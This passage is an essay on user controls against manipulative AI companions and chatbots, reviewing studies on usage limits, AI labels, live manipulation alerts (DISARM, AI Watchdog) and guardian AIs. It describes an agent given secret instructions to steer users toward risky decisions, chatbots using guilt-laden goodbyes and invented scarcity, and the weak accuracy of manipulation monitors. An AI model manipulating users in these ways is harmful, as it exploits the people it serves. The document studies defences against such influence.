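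People often want someone to persuade them. El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, give the examples of educational coaching and weight management. They also accept that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice. An AI fitness coach might cite good evidence for exercise and shame a user about his body in the same session. A lawmaker has to decide for everyone how much of this mix to allow, but a setting could let one user choose the evidence alone and another choose the shaming as well.

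The argument fits Frankfurt's theory. At lunchtime, Carol wants to be someone who goes to bed on time, and a midnight limit on the app enforces that second-order volition. At midnight she may resent the limit, and it is not obvious why her earlier self should overrule her later one. Watson could answer that the limit reflects what she judges most worth doing. But she may have a good reason to change her mind, such as a cancelled shift. A good control would let her act on such a reason while making it harder to give in to a passing temptation.

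User control works in practice only if people use the controls and the controls function even when the company would prefer that they didn't.

### What the tools do

Some tools change what users see. EU law requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling the user, such as a chronological one. Middleware lets users choose an outside provider to rank the posts on a platform. The social network Bluesky, for example, lets people subscribe to feeds designed by other users. Middleware lets people avoid a platform's engagement-based ranking without leaving their friends, but an outside provider funded by advertising would have the same reason to hold their attention.

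Middleware is harder to apply to an AI companion, because a companion writes its own messages instead of choosing from existing posts. It could still work if the app drafted several replies and let an outside program pick one. The reward models in the persuasion experiments picked replies this way, but here Carol would choose how the replies are scored.

Memory and personalisation settings control what information a chatbot has about the user when it replies. With memory off, the companion would start each evening with no record that Carol feels guilty easily, but also no record of her sister's name. Turning memory off might help limit attachment, but it would probably do little to protect her political opinions, since personal information added less than half a point to the persuasive effect in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments.

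Usage limits block an app after a time the user sets. Delays make her wait before she opens an app, extends a limit or acts on advice. Labels and alerts tell her about the influence but don't remove it. A label usually identifies a message as AI-written, while a live alert appears during a conversation when a monitoring program detects a manipulative tactic.

A guardian AI is a personal AI system that screens other systems on the user's behalf. It could issue alerts, replace a goodbye that expresses loneliness with "Goodnight", or deal with a hotel's chatbot itself so that the user never reads the sales talk.

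### Limits people set for themselves

The best evidence on usage limits comes from phones. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) look back on an experiment they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. Participants installed an app that recorded how long they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. Some could also set a daily limit for each, which took effect the next day. Nobody required or paid them to set limits, but 89% did. Over 12 weeks, the group that could set limits spent 22 minutes a day less on these apps than the control group, or about 16% less.

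The fall in use alone doesn't show that people gained autonomy, because a government curfew would also reduce use. Better evidence is that participants were willing to pay $4.20 on average to keep the tool for three weeks. Someone who pays to restrict herself expects to make choices later that she disagrees with now. Using an economic model, the researchers estimate that participants would have spent 48 fewer minutes a day on social media without self-control problems. The limits reduced use by a little under half that amount.

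Individual participants varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. This favours user control over uniform rules, because a compulsory limit strict enough to help the heaviest users would also restrict many people who don't need it.

The limits also reduced self-reported signs of addiction, such as losing sleep or using the phone for longer than intended, but they did not significantly improve overall well-being. The researchers had guided people in choosing limits that matched their ideal use, and they expect that offering the feature without this guidance would have had a smaller effect.

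A limit that is easy to override may not restrain anyone, but people may abandon a tool they can never override. Allcott and colleagues therefore let some participants extend a limit immediately, made others wait two, five or 20 minutes, and didn't let the rest extend it at all. The reasoning behind the delay is that temptation may fade faster than a good reason does. Carol's pang of guilt might pass in five minutes, whereas a cancelled shift would still be cancelled. The researchers regard the right amount of friction as an open question.

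Unlike Instagram, an AI companion could spend the last minute before the limit pleading with Carol to extend it. The limit would probably work better if her phone enforced it and the companion couldn't message her while she waited.

People may want to control how they use an app as well as how long they use it. In *SwitchTube*, Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) surveyed 606 American YouTube users, about half of whom were trying to change their use or planned to within a month. About a third of their goals were to watch less, and about half were to watch different things, such as more educational videos and less comedy.

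The researchers then built an app with two modes, one that opened with recommendations and one that opened with a search box. For three weeks, 46 people who wanted to change their habits tried each mode alone and a version that let them switch. The switchable version gave them a greater sense of agency, and they found it more satisfying and better suited to their goals. Participants valued being able to start with a search and explore from there, though easy switching could have defeated the purpose by letting them return to the recommendations whenever they felt tempted. An AI companion could similarly have a weeknight mode that ends conversations promptly and a weekend mode that lets them run longer.

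A newer trial put obstacles inside the chatbot itself. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, gave 24 people short writing tasks and six awkward designs. One revealed each reply for only 15 seconds at a time. Another made people draft their own answer before they saw the chatbot's. All six designs made the work slower and more demanding than an ordinary chatbot, but they also made people feel the writing was more their own. Such designs could help users like those in Sharma and colleagues' study who sent messages an AI had drafted and later felt the words weren't theirs.

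The obstacles helped people when the extra effort went into the task, and hindered them when it went into operating the interface. Since the researchers chose the obstacles, the trial doesn't show whether people would impose them on themselves.

### Labels

Labelling messages as AI-generated is cheap and popular with lawmakers, but it seems to do little to make them less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) had 1,601 Americans read a message written by GPT-4o in support of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

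The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The labels made no significant difference, even though nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it. Judging by the 95% confidence interval, the AI label reduced persuasion by at most 1.7 points compared with no label, less than a fifth of the messages' average effect.

The results of some earlier experiments seem to conflict with this. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought an AI had written them. But judging how persuasive an argument is differs from being persuaded by it. In another experiment in the survey, learning that an AI had written some advice made people rate the source as less competent but didn't make them less willing to use the advice.

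Even warning people that an AI system is biased can fail to protect them from its influence. Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues asked people to write short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal, while an AI that the researchers had biased towards one side suggested ways to finish their sentences. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the two experiments included more than 2,500 people. Those who saw the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale, even if they accepted none of them. About three quarters of those who had the AI's help found its suggestions reasonable and balanced. Naaman says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* that the team warned people about the bias both before and after, but that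 neither warning helped.

By contrast, Orchinik and Rand's short warning roughly halved the effect of a persuasive chatbot. The difference may be that people can easily treat a chatbot as an opponent, while an autocomplete suggestion appears as the end of their own sentence. Naaman now writes down his own thoughts before asking an AI for help, much as Chen and Gero's drafting design required.

### Alerts during the conversation

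Live alerts have done better. In the trial described in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, 488 American adults asked an AI agent for advice on a subject they felt unsure about. The agent had secret instructions to steer them towards something harmful, such as risky decisions if they asked about managing money. The researchers randomly assigned 238 people to see alerts from an interface called DISARM, while the other 250 talked to the same agent without alerts.

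After the chatbot's third reply, a notice warned participants in the alert group that the chatbot could be manipulative. The notice also named the kind of pressure in the latest reply and tagged earlier replies that had used a manipulative tactic. From then on, a tag under each manipulative reply identified the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Participants could open the reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, along with the name of the tactic, how it might influence them, and the hidden incentive it might serve. A summary modelled on a nutrition label tracked the tactics across the whole conversation.

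Before and after the conversation, participants rated how true they thought a statement was, from 0 to 100. Their ratings moved 15.3 points towards the agent's goal without alerts and 3.3 points with them, a reduction of 78%.

It is unclear how much of this came from naming the tactics, because the comparison group received no warning and a general warning had a large effect in Orchinik and Rand's trial. A third group that saw only the opening notice would have helped to separate the effect of naming the tactics from that of a general warning. The agent also had instructions to back off when someone resisted, so an alert that prompted one objection may have spared the participant further pressure. Because everyone in this trial faced a manipulator, the result can't show whether alerts also make people reject honest advice.

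A bigger practical problem is that DISARM's alerts relied on the agent's own record, made before each reply, of which tactic it was going to use. A company that wanted to manipulate its users would be unlikely to share such a record. When the researchers asked another AI model to identify the tactics from the text alone, its labels barely matched those of two human readers, scoring about 0.1 at best on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The readers scored only 0.35 to 0.49 with each other, so part of the difficulty is that people disagree about what counts as manipulation.

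Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested alerts that did not rely on the chatbot itself. Their AI Watchdog, an animated dog beside the chat window, warned people when a separate model detected a dark pattern. People who saw the warnings went along with the chatbot's steering 53.7% of the time, compared with 71.7% for people with no help. A third group, who had to write a response to each warning, went along with it 63.0% of the time, which was not significantly different from either of the other groups. With about 30 people per group, the trial could easily have missed real differences between the designs.

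### Why an alert might work where a label fails

An argument is equally good whoever wrote it, so an AI label gives readers little reason to discount it. Gallegos and colleagues had also corrected the factual errors in their messages, so readers who were persuaded despite the label may have been reasoning well.

An alert can show users which part of a message to discount. If it highlights "only two rooms left" and explains that the chatbot invented the scarcity, Carol can disregard that phrase and still use the rest of the advice. The alert also arrives while she is deciding, so she doesn't have to remember a lesson from months ago. The DISARM researchers connect this with the persuasion knowledge model, a theory from consumer psychology. It holds that when people recognise an attempt to influence them, they can come to see the message as part of somebody's strategy instead of neutral advice.

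The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, people who saw the alerts challenged the agent's claims about six times as often as they challenged its motives, which fits the idea that the alerts helped them examine the advice. But about 40% of their messages showed no resistance, and the researchers did not analyse the other group's messages in the same way.

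AI Watchdog also made people less likely to follow the chatbot, but it didn't make them better at flagging manipulation. Across the whole trial, 80% of participants flagged no manipulative messages. An alert may therefore work partly by interrupting people at the right time, even if they don't learn to recognise the tactic.

If so, an alert need not tell Carol anything new about the lonely goodbye. Reminding her that she had planned to stop at midnight might help her more than telling her that the message was an appeal to guilt.

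### Defaults and ignored controls

Critics of user control object that few people change default settings. Allcott and colleagues agree that people rarely use the limits built into most major platforms and devices, partly because companies bury them in menus. Yet nearly a quarter of their participants expressed interest in setting limits, and 89% of those who received the tool used it. Low use is therefore poor evidence that people are happy with the defaults, but it does mean a control can exist for years without protecting many people.

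The researchers suggest that governments could require companies to prompt users regularly, or to start with a limit that users can adjust or turn off. Every app has some default, and at present the company chooses it, though such a requirement does seem to bring back the regulator that user control was supposed to replace. Alternatively, the app could ask users in their first conversation when they want to stop each night, so that nobody else has to choose for them.

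Companies can also make controls that are easy to ignore. Lukoff and colleagues cite Apple's Screen Time, which lets people dismiss a limit when the time runs out. Stricter controls can be hard to stick with. In research on a tool called HabitLab, users tended to start with demanding restrictions and move to easier ones, though they kept hoping to return to the harder ones.

A company that profits when people spend more time on its product may prefer a weak control, which loses it little revenue and gives it something to show critics. User control therefore needs some legal support, at least to stop companies from hiding the off switch or pressing people to override their own limits.

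Some of the people most at risk may be the least likely to use controls. Allcott and colleagues found that adults consistently underestimated their future use. The researchers suspect that teenagers will show little demand for limits, because many have not settled on how much use is good for them.

Users also can't solve some problems by changing their own settings. A person who wants to leave a social network may stay because her friends are on it. A voter who screens out persuasive chatbots still has to live under the government her neighbours elect.

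### Depending on a guardian

A guardian AI could partly solve the problem of defaults, because Carol could set it up once and have it manage the controls in all her other apps. It could also check 37 claims in the time it takes her to read them. But it would have to be very accurate.

Suppose a guardian detects 90% of manipulative messages and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 20 in every 1,000 messages are manipulative, it will flag 18 of those and 49 honest ones, so nearly three quarters of its alerts will be false. Carol might start ignoring them, as people do with repeated security warnings, or she might believe them and reject good advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite an experiment in which faulty monitors steered people away from accurate content. If guardians became common, tuning a companion for engagement would favour the pleas that guardians missed.

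Even an accurate guardian would leave Carol relying on one AI system to protect her from others. Fan and colleagues criticise detection tools for treating people as passive recipients, and someone who always used a guardian might get little practice at refusing. Dworkin could reply that Carol is only delegating, as she might leave her taxes to an accountant, if she has thought about the choice and could take the task back. But a guardian would have access to her private conversations and control how much of them she saw, which would give its owner a good opportunity to manipulate her. For instance, the owner might tune it to exaggerate threats so that customers renew their subscriptions out of fear.

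Some design choices would reduce this risk. Poonsiriwong and colleagues built AI Watchdog with a model that anyone can download, partly so that future versions could run on a user's own device without sending conversations to another company. A guardian should also let Carol see anything it has changed or removed, so that she can check its judgement. Its maker should not earn more when she talks longer or buys something. The duty of loyalty that Richards and Hartzog propose would suit a guardian, since its whole purpose would be to protect her.

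The DISARM researchers also worry about a "protective honeypot", an interface that warns people about manipulation but implies that it is safe to carry on talking. They want alerts to offer clear ways to leave as well as ways to resist. A guardian that rewrote messages could make this problem worse. In De Freitas and colleagues' study, pleas to stay made people more inclined to quit an app. If a guardian turned every such plea into a polite goodnight, Carol might stay for years with a companion she would have left if she had seen how it behaved.
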